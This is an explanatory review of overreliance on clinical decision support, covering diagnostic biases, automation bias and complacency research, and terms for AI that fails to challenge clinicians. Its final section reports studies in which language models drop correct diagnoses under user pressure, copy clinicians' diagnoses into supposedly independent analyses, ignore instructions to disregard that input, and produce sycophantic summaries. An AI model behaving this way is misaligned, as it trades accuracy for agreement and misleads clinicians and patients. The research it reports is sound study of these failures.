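# Overreliance on AI in clinical decision support, and the terms for systems that fail to challenge clinicians

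## What can go wrong when a clinician and a decision support system agree?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. It ranges from pop-up warnings that two drugs interact to assistants that discuss a whole case in prose. Programs of the 1970s such as MYCIN used hand-written rules to imitate expert diagnosis, while many clinicians now use chat-based assistants instead (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, 2026). By 2017, more than 90% of hospitals and 80% of clinics had electronic health records with some form of CDS, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

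Decision support systems are appealing partly because they provide a second check on a fallible clinician. But when the two agree, usually nobody has a reason to look again, and the agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. The clinician may have taken the answer from the software, the software's output may have been based on the clinician's own view, or something misleading about the patient may have led both to the same mistake.

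Older instruments posed this problem less sharply. A laboratory analyser, for example, supplies a number and leaves the interpretation to the clinician. Modern decision support supplies the interpretation itself, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, and that interpretation goes straight into the clinician's deliberation. Overreliance means relying on a system more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. The definition specifies the case at hand because software with an excellent average record can still be wrong about a particular patient.

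### From first impression to revision

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a fever, a cough that has brought up a little blood, and pain on the right side of her chest when she breathes in. Four days earlier she drove for eleven hours, and her left calf is slightly swollen. She has a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled from her leg and blocked an artery in her lungs. The triage nurse, who has two minutes for her, types "?pneumonia".

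Real clinicians make this mistake. *Pulmonary thromboembolism*, a case report, attributes a 63-year-old woman's misdiagnosis partly to the same three symptoms, which closely resembled those of pneumonia and pleurisy. Her doctors put other clues, including swollen legs and a raised D-dimer (a blood marker that rises when the body breaks down clots), down to her age and a general tendency to clot. Their hospital also lacked the equipment for a full CT scan of the lung arteries, which could have settled the diagnosis.

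The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle. The clinician gathers information from history, examination, tests and colleagues, interprets it, and forms a working diagnosis, which may be a single disease or a list of candidates (a "differential"). Each new finding should make some candidates more probable and others less, and the cycle continues until the clinician has enough information to act. Once one or two candidates remain, the clinician should check whether the leading one accounts for all the signs. Pneumonia accounts for the woman's fever and cough, but not for the signs in her calf.

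Clinicians do not need to be certain of a diagnosis before they act, and they need less certainty to order a test or start treatment when delay is dangerous. The National Academies list pulmonary embolism among the diagnoses that cannot wait. The patient's response to treatment is also evidence about the diagnosis, but it is weak, because a patient who improves on a drug may have improved for some other reason.

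The emergency physician reads the triage note, examines the woman and orders a chest X-ray, which shows a hazy patch at the base of the right lung. Infection can cause such a patch, as can a clot that cuts off blood supply to part of the lung. Her D-dimer is high, but infection can raise it too. The physician prescribes antibiotics, and by morning the fever is down.

Four concepts from the study of diagnostic error describe what is happening to her.

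*Anchoring* is staying too close to the first diagnosis or value considered. The physician started from "pneumonia" because it was on the triage screen, and then revised that estimate too little in response to later findings.

*Confirmation bias* is seeking or weighing evidence in a way that favors what one already believes. The physician sends sputum to the laboratory to identify the bacterium, does not order a scan of the lung arteries, and interprets the D-dimer result as another sign of infection.

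*Premature closure* is accepting a working diagnosis as final before verifying it properly, so the work-up stops. In the woman's case, the work-up stops when she starts antibiotics.

*Diagnostic momentum* occurs when a poorly supported diagnosis passes from one clinician or ward to the next, and each treats it as more settled than the last did. For example, if the day team drops the question mark from "pneumonia?" at the evening handover, the night team receives the patient as "58F, pneumonia, improving".

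Anchoring and confirmation bias are easy to confuse because both lead clinicians to keep a diagnosis despite evidence against it. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, distinguish them by timing and content. Anchoring affects how clinicians first weigh information, and even an arbitrary number can cause it. Confirmation bias requires a hypothesis, which then influences what clinicians look for and how they interpret it. The remedies also differ, since a delay or a different starting point may weaken an anchor, while confirmation bias calls for a deliberate search for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. Electronic records prominently display triage labels and earlier diagnoses, and Martínez and Martínez consider it an open question which of the two biases these displays trigger. An anchor can also help, for instance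 when a clinician who tends to ignore how common a disease is starts from its true frequency.

Usage of "premature closure" is less settled. UCSF's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence*, a 2025 primer, lists it as a bias, in the same entry as anchoring. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a consequence of a physician's confidence in an early, biased hypothesis, not a bias itself, and that the biasing information is to blame. Their usage is more helpful here because it directs attention to the sources of misleading information, which can now include software.

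Momentum is the one concept that involves other people from the start. UCSF singles out handovers as a high-risk moment for it. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* cites the observation that a label applied in emergency medicine tends to persist through handovers and later visits.

### What the software receives from the clinician

A system can echo a clinician's opinion only if it receives that opinion, and the main kinds of CDS differ a good deal in whether they do.

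The most common alerts warn about allergies, drug interactions and conflicts between a drug and a disease, or give guidance on doses, according to the eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical decision support (CDS) alerts*, a US government glossary. They are based on the order and the patient's record. If the woman has a recorded penicillin allergy and the physician orders amoxicillin, an alert appears and the physician picks another antibiotic. These alerts check the drug, so an order that passes every check is no evidence that she has pneumonia, though it may feel like a small endorsement of that diagnosis. Rules that do use the diagnosis don't check whether it is correct. For example, the standard set of pneumonia orders opens when someone types "pneumonia".

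**Risk scores** use mostly health records, vital signs and laboratory results to estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or general deterioration. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* reviews many of them. They have no field for the clinician's opinion, but that opinion can affect the score through the clinician's actions. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* notes that some tests are in the record only because a doctor already suspected the disease.

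Clinicians' actions contain a surprising amount of information about a patient's risk. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) built models from administrative data alone for 42.9 million hospital admissions. When the data included the first day's charges, which largely reflect what doctors were worried about, the models predicted death in hospital with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.89, close to published models that use the full record. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

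How much this matters varies by model. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares evaluations of two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model, from a large American health records vendor. An early version had an AUC of 0.62 over all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. This fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when evaluators excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning. For an updated version, excluding predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures barely changed the AUC, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Yang and colleagues caution that a cut-off also changes which patients are in the sample, so the size of the drop does not directly measure the clinicians' contribution.

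The physician treating the woman with the clot suspects infection and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. If the ward's sepsis score counts such orders, they will raise it, and the physician may read the higher score as new evidence of infection.

**Image readers** take a scan and return a label, a marked area or a map of probabilities. *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* (Eryol, 2026) classifies systems by their output in this way, and the description also applies to human medicine. An image reader that works only from the pixels is more independent of the referring doctor than a radiologist is, because it never receives the doctor's suspected diagnosis. Radiologists usually see that diagnosis on the request form, and it can mislead them. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives the example of a request that reads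 "young patient with palpable mass, probable Crohn's disease", which may lead the radiologist to see Crohn's disease and discount a cancer.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from text and responds in free-form prose to whatever the user writes. *A roadmap for medical large language models* describes how such an assistant can discuss a case with a clinician, summarising the findings, pointing out gaps and conflicts, and outlining possible explanations. It relies on the information the clinician supplies. Rahdari and colleagues observed and interviewed twelve clinicians and found that they readily typed in rich detail about a case but used the model mostly for lookup, picking out one confirming cue and moving on.

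Our physician might type, "58-year-old woman with pneumonia, penicillin allergy, which antibiotic?" The physician's opinion is now a premise of the question. The query omits the calf and the eleven-hour drive, because someone who believes the patient has pneumonia has no reason to mention them. An assistant that reads the chart directly would avoid some of these omissions, but the label "pneumonia" appears in the chart notes too.

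### Three routes to a shared error

By the next morning, the physician and the software have both diagnosed the woman with pneumonia. The record shows that the diagnoses match but contains little about how that happened.

The clinician may have yielded to the system. Suppose the physician had noticed the calf and was about to request the arterial scan, but decided against it when the image reader returned "consolidation, pneumonia likely". Human-factors researchers study this as automation bias, which is favouring an automated suggestion over other evidence, and automation complacency, which is checking the system too little. Sánchez contrasts two patterns of reliance. In the calibrated pattern, clinicians form their own hypotheses first, treat the output as one item of evidence and investigate any disagreement. In the uncalibrated pattern, they anchor on the output and settle disagreements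 by deferring to it. Sánchez proposes these as the ends of a continuum, and nobody has shown that clinicians fall into two such types.

Alternatively, the system may have yielded to the clinician. The language model would have listed pulmonary embolism as a possible diagnosis if it had been given only the findings, but the physician asked about antibiotics for pneumonia, and it returned a sensible plan for pneumonia. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view, whether or not that view is right. The sepsis score that rose after the physician's own orders is a subtler example that involves no conversation. In both cases, the system returns the physician's own opinion in a form that looks like a second opinion. Advising the physician to trust the software less would not have addressed the source of the error in the pneumonia case, because the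 physician believed the diagnosis was pneumonia before opening the program.

In the remaining case, the physician and the image reader assessed the X-ray independently, so neither deferred to the other, but the hazy patch misled both. Al Essa and colleagues use the term "salient distracting findings" for conspicuous features that point strongly to the wrong disease. One of their written cases describes a man with cirrhosis of the liver whose history of prostate cancer suggests that the cancer has returned. If most hazy patches in a model's training images were pneumonia, the model is likely to misdiagnose the same unusual patient that the doctor does.

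Separate judgements are not enough, because the physician and the software may miss the same cases. Suppose, for illustration, that each misses one embolism in ten. If the misses are statistically independent, both will miss one embolism in a hundred. If they fall on the same patients, both will miss ten in a hundred, and the second reader adds nothing. The rate for a real pair will be somewhere between these, or even below one in a hundred if each tends to be good where the other is poor. According to Sánchez, people and algorithms tend to fail in different ways, people through anchoring and fatigue, algorithms through skewed data and spurious shortcuts. This gives some hope that their failures overlap less, but the overlap has to be measured.

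The routes call for different precautions. A physician who writes down a diagnosis before looking at the system's output has some protection against deferring to it. But if that diagnosis is then entered into the system, the output may be biased toward it. Neither writing the diagnosis down first nor keeping it out of the system helps when the X-ray itself is misleading. Catching that error takes new evidence, in this case a scan of the arteries.

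They can also occur one after another. The day physician's label shapes the language model's summary of the case, and the night physician, who has never examined the woman, accepts the summary. Diagnostic momentum has always involved people copying a label from other people, but here the software also copies it, and its copy looks like an independent assessment.

### The cost of rejecting good advice

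If the software had flagged a possible embolism and the physician had dismissed it, the woman would still have gone without her scan. This is underreliance, which means giving a system less weight than its accuracy in the case warrants and so rejecting correct advice.

When software gives too many warnings or targets them poorly, clinicians often stop reading them, which AHRQ calls alert fatigue. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to fatigue and workload as much as to the model's failures. Mirugwe calls the result the "silent override". Much of that overriding may have been reasonable, since ignoring a false alarm does no harm, but the harm comes from ignoring correct alerts along with the false ones.

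Less reliance is not always better. A hospital could eliminate overreliance by switching its decision support systems off, but it would also lose their help in catching errors. An evaluation of any intervention meant to make clinicians more sceptical should count both the wrong advice they stopped accepting and the right advice they began to reject.

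## What do human-factors researchers mean by automation bias and complacency?

Medical authors took most of their vocabulary for overreliance from human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment. The field developed around jobs such as flying aircraft and running control rooms, where people relied on machines too much or too little decades before hospitals bought decision support.

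The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in 1983, as Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) recount in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*. A company installs an automatic controller because it does a job more reliably than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. The operator still has to know the job well to recognise a fault and take over.

Accident investigators called poor monitoring "complacency" but seldom defined the term. *Complacency*, a review of the term by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes a 1981 talk in which the researcher Earl Wiener asked whether the word was useful for air safety at all. He noted the paradox that experience and training, which ought to prevent accidents, were said to cause complacency. Nobody measured its effects in the laboratory for another decade.

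### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand. An automated routine monitored the system's gauges for malfunctions but missed some, which the participants had to catch.

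The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants it stayed constant, at either 87.5% or about 56%. For others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the groups' detection rates differed widely. Participants with constant reliability caught roughly a third of the automation's failures, compared with about four fifths for those with variable reliability. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

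So the participants could read the gauges, but they stopped doing so when other work competed for their attention. The study mainly compared automation whose reliability was constant with automation whose reliability varied, so it does not show that people check more reliable systems less. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) later found evidence for that claim, as participants became worse at detecting failures when reliability rose.

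A hospital ward resembles the first experiment more than the second. A nurse with six patients and a sepsis score running in the background has plenty of manual tasks, and the score behaves much the same from one hour to the next.

### Doing what the machine suggests, and not doing what it omits

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka focused on decisions rather than monitoring. In *Automation bias* (1998), they and their colleagues define the bias as using automated cues as a shortcut in place of careful information seeking. It leads people to make *commission errors*, in which they follow a system's wrong advice, and *omission errors*, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them.

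The emergency physician in the hypothetical embolism case makes a commission error if they drop the plan for an arterial scan because an image reader returned "pneumonia likely". They make an omission error if they never consider the scan because no alert flagged a clot.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simple flight task. All of them had instruments that were always right, and half also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. When the computer failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the computer recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the difference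 between the groups as a warning about cockpit design.

Those percentages cover only the events on which the computer failed, so we can't tell from them whether an aid that is usually right would improve performance over a whole flight. They do show that an imperfect aid can make people worse at spotting something they would almost always have spotted alone.

Professionals make these errors too. Mosier and Skitka's team tested airline pilots in a simulator with screen-based instruments. In one event, a false message reported an engine fire that no other instrument supported, and pilots shut the engine down. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots were likely to "remember" supporting cues that had never appeared. This complicates investigations of diagnostic errors that rely on asking the clinician what they saw, because the clinician may remember evidence that would have justified the decision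 but was never there.

The same experiment tested making pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made both omission and commission errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible reason is that trained people can question a recommendation they see on a screen, but nothing reminds them of the training when an alert is missing.

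### Too much trust, too little, and the right amount

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, placed these failures in a wider scheme. They called overreliance *misuse* and underreliance *disuse*. Misuse shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Abuse* was their term for designers and managers automating whatever they can and leaving people the remaining tasks, without considering how well people can do them. This encourages both misuse and disuse.

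False alarms are the usual cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of them to designers who ignored how rare the target condition is. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 patients in a hypothetical ward are developing sepsis. An alarm that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly fires for 10% of the other patients will produce 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones. About five alerts in six will be wrong, which predictably leads to alert fatigue.

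Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, asked how much people should rely on automation. They define trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not determine it. For example, a clinician who distrusts a tool may still follow it when there is no time for anything else. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, and distrust leads to disuse.

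They added two requirements. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in the system's capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. *Specificity* is whether trust applies to particular functions and occasions or to the system as a whole. A physician might trust a language model on antibiotic doses but doubt it on unusual presentations, or trust an image reader except when the film is blurred.

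Specificity matters most for an individual patient. A physician who trusts a tool 90% because it is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average, but will still accept its error about the woman with the clot if nothing marks her case as different. Investigating disagreements, as in the calibrated pattern Sánchez describes, would not catch that error because the physician and the tool agree.

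### How attention connects bias and complacency

For years researchers studied complacency and automation bias separately, the first in monitoring tasks and the second in decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both literatures and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

1. A person has some tendency to check an automated system less closely, which Parasuraman and Manzey call *complacency potential*. The system's reliability and consistency raise it, and so do the person's own attitudes to technology.

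2. Circumstances decide whether the tendency takes effect. When other tasks compete for attention, or the person is tired, attention moves away from the automated task.

3. The person then either stops looking at the underlying information or looks at it without taking it in. A physician can open the D-dimer result, see that it is high, and never weigh it against the image reader's label.

4. If the system is right, the lapse has no visible effect. If it stays silent when it should have given a warning, an omission error follows. If it gives wrong advice, a commission error follows.

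5. The result changes the tendency in step 1. Every uneventful shift teaches the person that checking was unnecessary, a process that psychologists call learned carelessness. A failure that the person notices has the opposite effect.

The first and last steps explain why high reliability makes matters worse. It raises trust and removes the experiences that would correct excessive trust. Suppose a system errs once in 200 cases and a clinician checks one case in ten at random. The clinician will catch an error about once in 2,000 cases, which could take years. Workload matters at the second step, which fits the 1993 result that people monitored well when they had no other task.

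The model also helps explain some unwelcome findings. Parasuraman and Manzey report that experts and novices are both susceptible, that practice does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The last claim is a little too strong, because training reduced commission errors in the study of crews. Under the model, practice with a reliable system should not cure complacency, because it mostly adds uneventful shifts.

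It is less clear whether one process underlies both errors. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* reports an experiment that separated them. Participants controlled a simulated industrial process with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. The aid then either stopped giving advice, which tested complacency, or gave wrong advice, which tested automation bias. Wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy far more than missing advice did. Inattention may contribute to both errors, but a person given a wrong answer has to overcome its influence as well as make the diagnosis unaided.

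### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Some human-factors researchers think the field should never have adopted the term "complacency". In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that looks like a scientific explanation. They object that researchers replace one vague label with another instead of breaking it into things they can measure, that no observation could show the explanation to be false, and that people apply it to situations it wasn't developed for. The definitions Aerossurance collects give the first objection some support, since authors have equated complacency with boredom, overconfidence, contentment and a low index of suspicion, among other things.

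The second charge is circularity. *The danger of losing situation awareness* (Dekker, 2015) repeats the researcher John Flach's argument that researchers explain an operator's loss of situation awareness (an accurate grasp of what is going on) by complacency, then cite that same loss as evidence that the operator was complacent. Dekker explicitly applies this criticism to Parasuraman and Manzey's model.

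Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki put the objection most precisely in 2000. Judging that someone checked too little requires knowing how much checking would have been enough. Let *p* be the probability that the system has failed since the last look, *L* the loss if the failure continues, and *c* the loss from looking, including the neglect of other tasks. In the simplest case, looking is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *c*. With a very reliable system, *p* is small, so even an ideal monitor will look rarely and sometimes miss a failure. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. Aerossurance quotes their conclusion that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

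One attempt to supply the missing standard had mixed results. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a calculation of the best schedule for looking at an automated task in a flight simulation. That schedule was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the calculation to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently, as the complacency account would suggest. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and complacency should have made it worse.

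The dispute has consequences outside the laboratory. Dekker describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator who "lost situation awareness" had been negligent. He also imagines a cross-examination in which a lawyer gets a doctor to agree that good care requires accurate situation awareness, then asks about a drug reaction the patient had 18 years earlier in another state. The doctor did not know about it, and so fails the standard they just accepted. Electronic records make this line of questioning easier, because after almost any error someone can find the decisive fact on a screen the clinician could have opened.

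Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the folk-model charge in 2008 by defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust, but not complacency. They argued that a large body of experiments supports these three constructs, and that researchers can measure each one separately from performance, through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. This answers the complaint that the constructs are only names for bad outcomes.

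Measuring how much people check is a better way to identify complacency than inferring it from bad outcomes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had participants diagnose faults in a simulated spacecraft life-support system with the help of an automated aid. The experimenters knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, and counted how many of those readings participants opened. They could therefore identify insufficient checking while the aid was still right, before any bad outcome. This does not fully answer Moray and Inagaki's objection, because complete verification may be more than a sensible person would do when time is short.

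Even good measurement does not resolve the objection about blame. A count of unopened readings shows that someone did not look, but not whether the cause was the person, the workload or a screen that put the readings four clicks away. Parasuraman and Manzey's own model includes all of these. Hollnagel and Dekker complain more generally that the field treats human variability as a defect and overlooks how often it makes up for poor design. A tally of automation errors would miss the work described in a study they cite, of anaesthetic teams who received new monitors for heart surgery. Before each operation, the staff went through an elaborate set-up so that the display would let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure, and they came to call the result the "normal" screen.

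"Complacency" can reasonably describe checking that falls short of a stated requirement. It adds nothing to the explanation of an accident until someone has specified the requirement and asked why the person did not meet it.

### From cockpits to clinics

Two systematic reviews applied these ideas to healthcare before language models arrived. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, found 74 relevant studies across several fields. In their pooled results on clinical decision support, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. They also found that factors known from aviation, such as trust, workload, time pressure and the user's experience, appeared to matter for clinicians.

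Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, tested the assumption, held by most human-factors researchers, that automation bias arises only when people juggle several tasks. Some of the 40 studies they included found it in people doing a single task. Those tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and checking the system's answer took considerable mental work. The evidence was thin, since only six of the studies came from healthcare and few tested the bias statistically against a control group. Even so, it suggests that difficulty in checking can lead to automation bias, as a second task does in a cockpit.

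Some kinds of CDS take far more effort to verify than others. This effort is part of *c* in the formula above. A physician can check an alert about a penicillin allergy in seconds by opening the allergy list. To check "pneumonia likely", the physician has to reread the X-ray, examine the patient again and perhaps order another scan. Fully verifying a diagnosis can take as long as making it unaided, and then the system saves time only for clinicians who don't fully verify it.

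Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that if an algorithm is too opaque for anyone to assess its reasons within a reasonable clinical time, the clinician is in fact letting it decide, even if the vendor calls the product decision support. They call this decision substitution. In their view, it makes little sense to blame the clinician for lax checking, because the product's design never allowed for checking.

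The meanings of these terms have shifted. Parasuraman and Manzey treated automation bias and complacency as different manifestations of a shared problem of attention. Janhonen and colleagues treat automation bias as a tendency to defer, and complacency as its consequence. It is clearer to define the two separately, with automation bias referring to how much weight a person gives a suggestion and complacency to how much checking they do.

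Alberdi et al. (2009), writing about omission errors with alerting systems and drawing on a healthcare case study, warn that the term "overreliance" hides several mechanisms. One reader may search less carefully because the software is also searching. Another may search just as carefully, find something doubtful, and dismiss it because the software did not mark it. Alberdi et al. note that organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. A reminder to stay vigilant might help the first reader but would do little for the second, who was already searching carefully.

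### Does monitoring describe a single consultation?

The monitoring model fits software that runs in the background well. A deterioration score tracks many patients for weeks and rarely fails, and staff have other work. They can become complacent about it, much as the 1993 participants did about their gauges.

A physician who opens an assistant, asks one question and closes it has no stream of signals to watch and no 20-minute period over which vigilance could fade. The physician asked for the advice and is reading it. Omission errors are also harder to define in this case, because they presuppose a system meant to prompt the user. If the physician asks which antibiotic to use and the assistant never mentions embolism, it is debatable whether the assistant failed or did what the physician asked.

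Still, parts of the older account apply. Commission errors need only a wrong answer and a person who accepts it. Lyell and Coiera's finding about single diagnostic tasks suggests that such errors can occur in one consultation when verification is hard. A physician who consults the assistant ten times a day is also supervising a mostly reliable system over the course of a month. Learned carelessness can build up across those consultations, so that the physician checks the two-hundredth answer less than the second. Because this complacency develops over many consultations, an experiment that gives each clinician a handful of cases will probably underestimate it.

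### When the advice depends on the person receiving it

All these concepts describe what a person does with a machine's output. In the classic experiments, that output did not depend on what the person thought. A pilot's suspicion of an engine fire did not make the fire warning more likely. Skitka and colleagues could decide in advance which recommendations would be wrong, because the students' beliefs could not change them.

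A language model that reads "58-year-old woman with pneumonia" does not meet this condition, and neither does a score that rises when the physician orders antibiotics. This affects how much the physician should learn from the system's agreement. Suppose the only candidates are pneumonia and embolism, and the physician is 60% sure of pneumonia. A system that judges from the findings alone picks the right diagnosis 80% of the time, whichever it is, and its errors are unrelated to the physician's. It is four times as likely to agree with a correct diagnosis as with a wrong one. Its agreement therefore raises the odds that the physician is right from 1.5 to 6, and the probability from 60% to about 86%.

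Now suppose that in half of all cases the system returns the diagnosis that the physician typed. It would then agree with a correct diagnosis 90% of the time and with a wrong one 60% of the time. Agreement should raise the physician's confidence from 60% to only about 69%. If the system always returned what the physician typed, confidence should stay at 60%.

| How often the system repeats the physician's diagnosis | Agrees when the physician is right | Agrees when the physician is wrong | Justified confidence after agreement |
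|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| Half the time | 90% | 60% | 69% |
| Always | 100% | 100% | 60% |

In all three rows, the system would score 80% on a test that supplied only the findings. A physician who calibrated their trust to that published score would be overconfident in the second and third rows, even though they had followed Lee and See's advice and used the best figure available. For their trust to be specific enough, the physician would have to distinguish questions in which they had already named a diagnosis from questions that contained only the findings.

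## What is a system that fails to challenge the clinician called?

There is no agreed term. Researchers who study language models usually call the behaviour "sycophancy". Clinical researchers have also used "content steering", "anchoring", "echoing" and "acquiescence", and "false confirmation" appears in the medical ethics literature. These terms differ in meaning. Some describe a change in the system's answer, others describe only a match between two answers, and several apply equally when the clinician is right.

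Suppose the physician treating the woman with the undiagnosed embolism now gives a language model all the patient's findings, including the swollen calf and the long drive, adds "I think this is pneumonia", and asks for the model's own list of possible diagnoses. The model puts pneumonia first. The right word for this depends largely on what the model would have answered without the physician's opinion, which the transcript doesn't show.

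### Sycophancy

The term "sycophancy" came into medicine from general research on language models, where it means favouring agreement with the user over factual accuracy (Sharma et al., 2024, and Malmqvist, 2025, cited in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* by Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026). *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for medical conversations. One suspected cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards the responses human raters prefer, because raters may prefer agreement (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). The word suggests flattery, but the definitions concern only behaviour, so it can apply even when nobody knows why a model agreed.

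Medical studies apply this definition in different ways. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses two tests. When the user's first question contains a false claim, any wrong answer that matches the claim counts as sycophancy. When the claim comes after the model has answered correctly, the model must shift from its correct answer towards the claim. The first test is looser, because the model might have given the same wrong answer without the claim. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* avoids this problem with "regressive sycophancy", in which a model gives the right diagnosis in response to a neutral prompt but the suggested wrong one when the prompt contains a misleading cue.

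Xiao and colleagues define a "clinical sycophancy event" as a model abandoning a correct belief to align with a user's wrong suggestion. Under their formula, a failure occurs when the model's first answer matches the true diagnosis (*ŷ₀* = *y\**) but its answer after any of three turns of pressure does not (*ŷₜ* ≠ *y\**). The formula is broader than their wording because it includes wrong answers the user never suggested.

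In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), simulated patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis that resembled the right one. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of those conversations but adopted the patient's diagnosis in only 15.7%. In the remaining 25.8%, it switched to some other diagnosis, which is better described as instability than as agreement. The study also applies "sycophancy" to deference to patients, so the term does not necessarily mean agreement with a clinician.

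The model's answer to the physician is regressive sycophancy if the model would have ranked embolism first from the findings alone. It is not if the model would have ranked pneumonia first anyway, but the answer would still count as sycophancy under the single-question test. The earlier question about which antibiotic to give for pneumonia is a borderline case, because the model may have correctly named a drug for pneumonia, as the physician asked. Calling that answer sycophancy extends the term to include failing to question a premise.

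A summary can be sycophantic without containing anything false. The research log entry *Sycophantic clinical summaries as a patient safety risk* (2026) quotes researchers at the University of Maryland School of Medicine warning that "sycophantic summaries" could emphasise facts that fit clinicians' existing suspicions. An example would be a summary for the night physician that opens with the woman's fever, cough and hazy X-ray and mentions her calf in the last line.

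### Content steering, echoing and "AI anchoring"

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, introduced the term *content steering* for a problem they consider related to sycophancy but distinct from it. Content steering occurs when a model includes the clinician's diagnoses or next steps in its own later analysis, beyond what it would have produced alone. They separate the two because content steering is harder to notice. A sycophantic reply may openly tell the physician they are right, whereas steered content looks like independent reasoning, even when the physician has told the model to do its own analysis.

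The definition of steering includes a comparison, so measuring it takes two runs. The researchers give the model the case alone and count how many of the clinician's items appear in its answer. They then give it the same case with the clinician's reasoning and count again, and the increase is the steering. They repeat each case 20 times because a model's answers vary from run to run.

For example, suppose the physician's list is pneumonia, pleurisy and bronchitis. From the findings alone, the model lists embolism, pneumonia and lung cancer. After seeing the physician's list, it returns pneumonia, pleurisy, bronchitis and embolism. The overlap rises from one of the physician's three diagnoses (33%) to all three (100%), an increase of 67 percentage points. The physician now sees their own diagnoses at the top of what is supposed to be a separate opinion, although the model has not endorsed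 their view and still lists embolism.

Content steering can also help. If the physician had listed embolism and the model had missed it, the same process would have added the right diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues found both helpful and harmful effects, but acknowledge that they could not easily separate better reasoning from copying when the clinician's list contained the correct answer. Because the term describes only where content came from, someone still has to judge whether it is correct.

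They use *echoing* more loosely, for the reappearance of something the clinician proposed. For example, a model echoes the physician if the physician suggests sending the woman home on tablets and the model's plan includes the same step. They focus mainly on harmful echoing, in which a model repeats a dangerous next step. Their breakdown by severity counts every harmful step that reappears after the model has seen it, including those the model would have proposed anyway.

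Everett and colleagues had earlier used a third term, *AI anchoring on clinician input*, for much the same pattern. Their trial compared showing clinicians the model's analysis first with having them enter their own answers first. In a sample of 58 cases chosen after the trial, the model's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the model went first and in 48% when the clinician did. The model sometimes followed the clinician's input despite instructions to disregard it.

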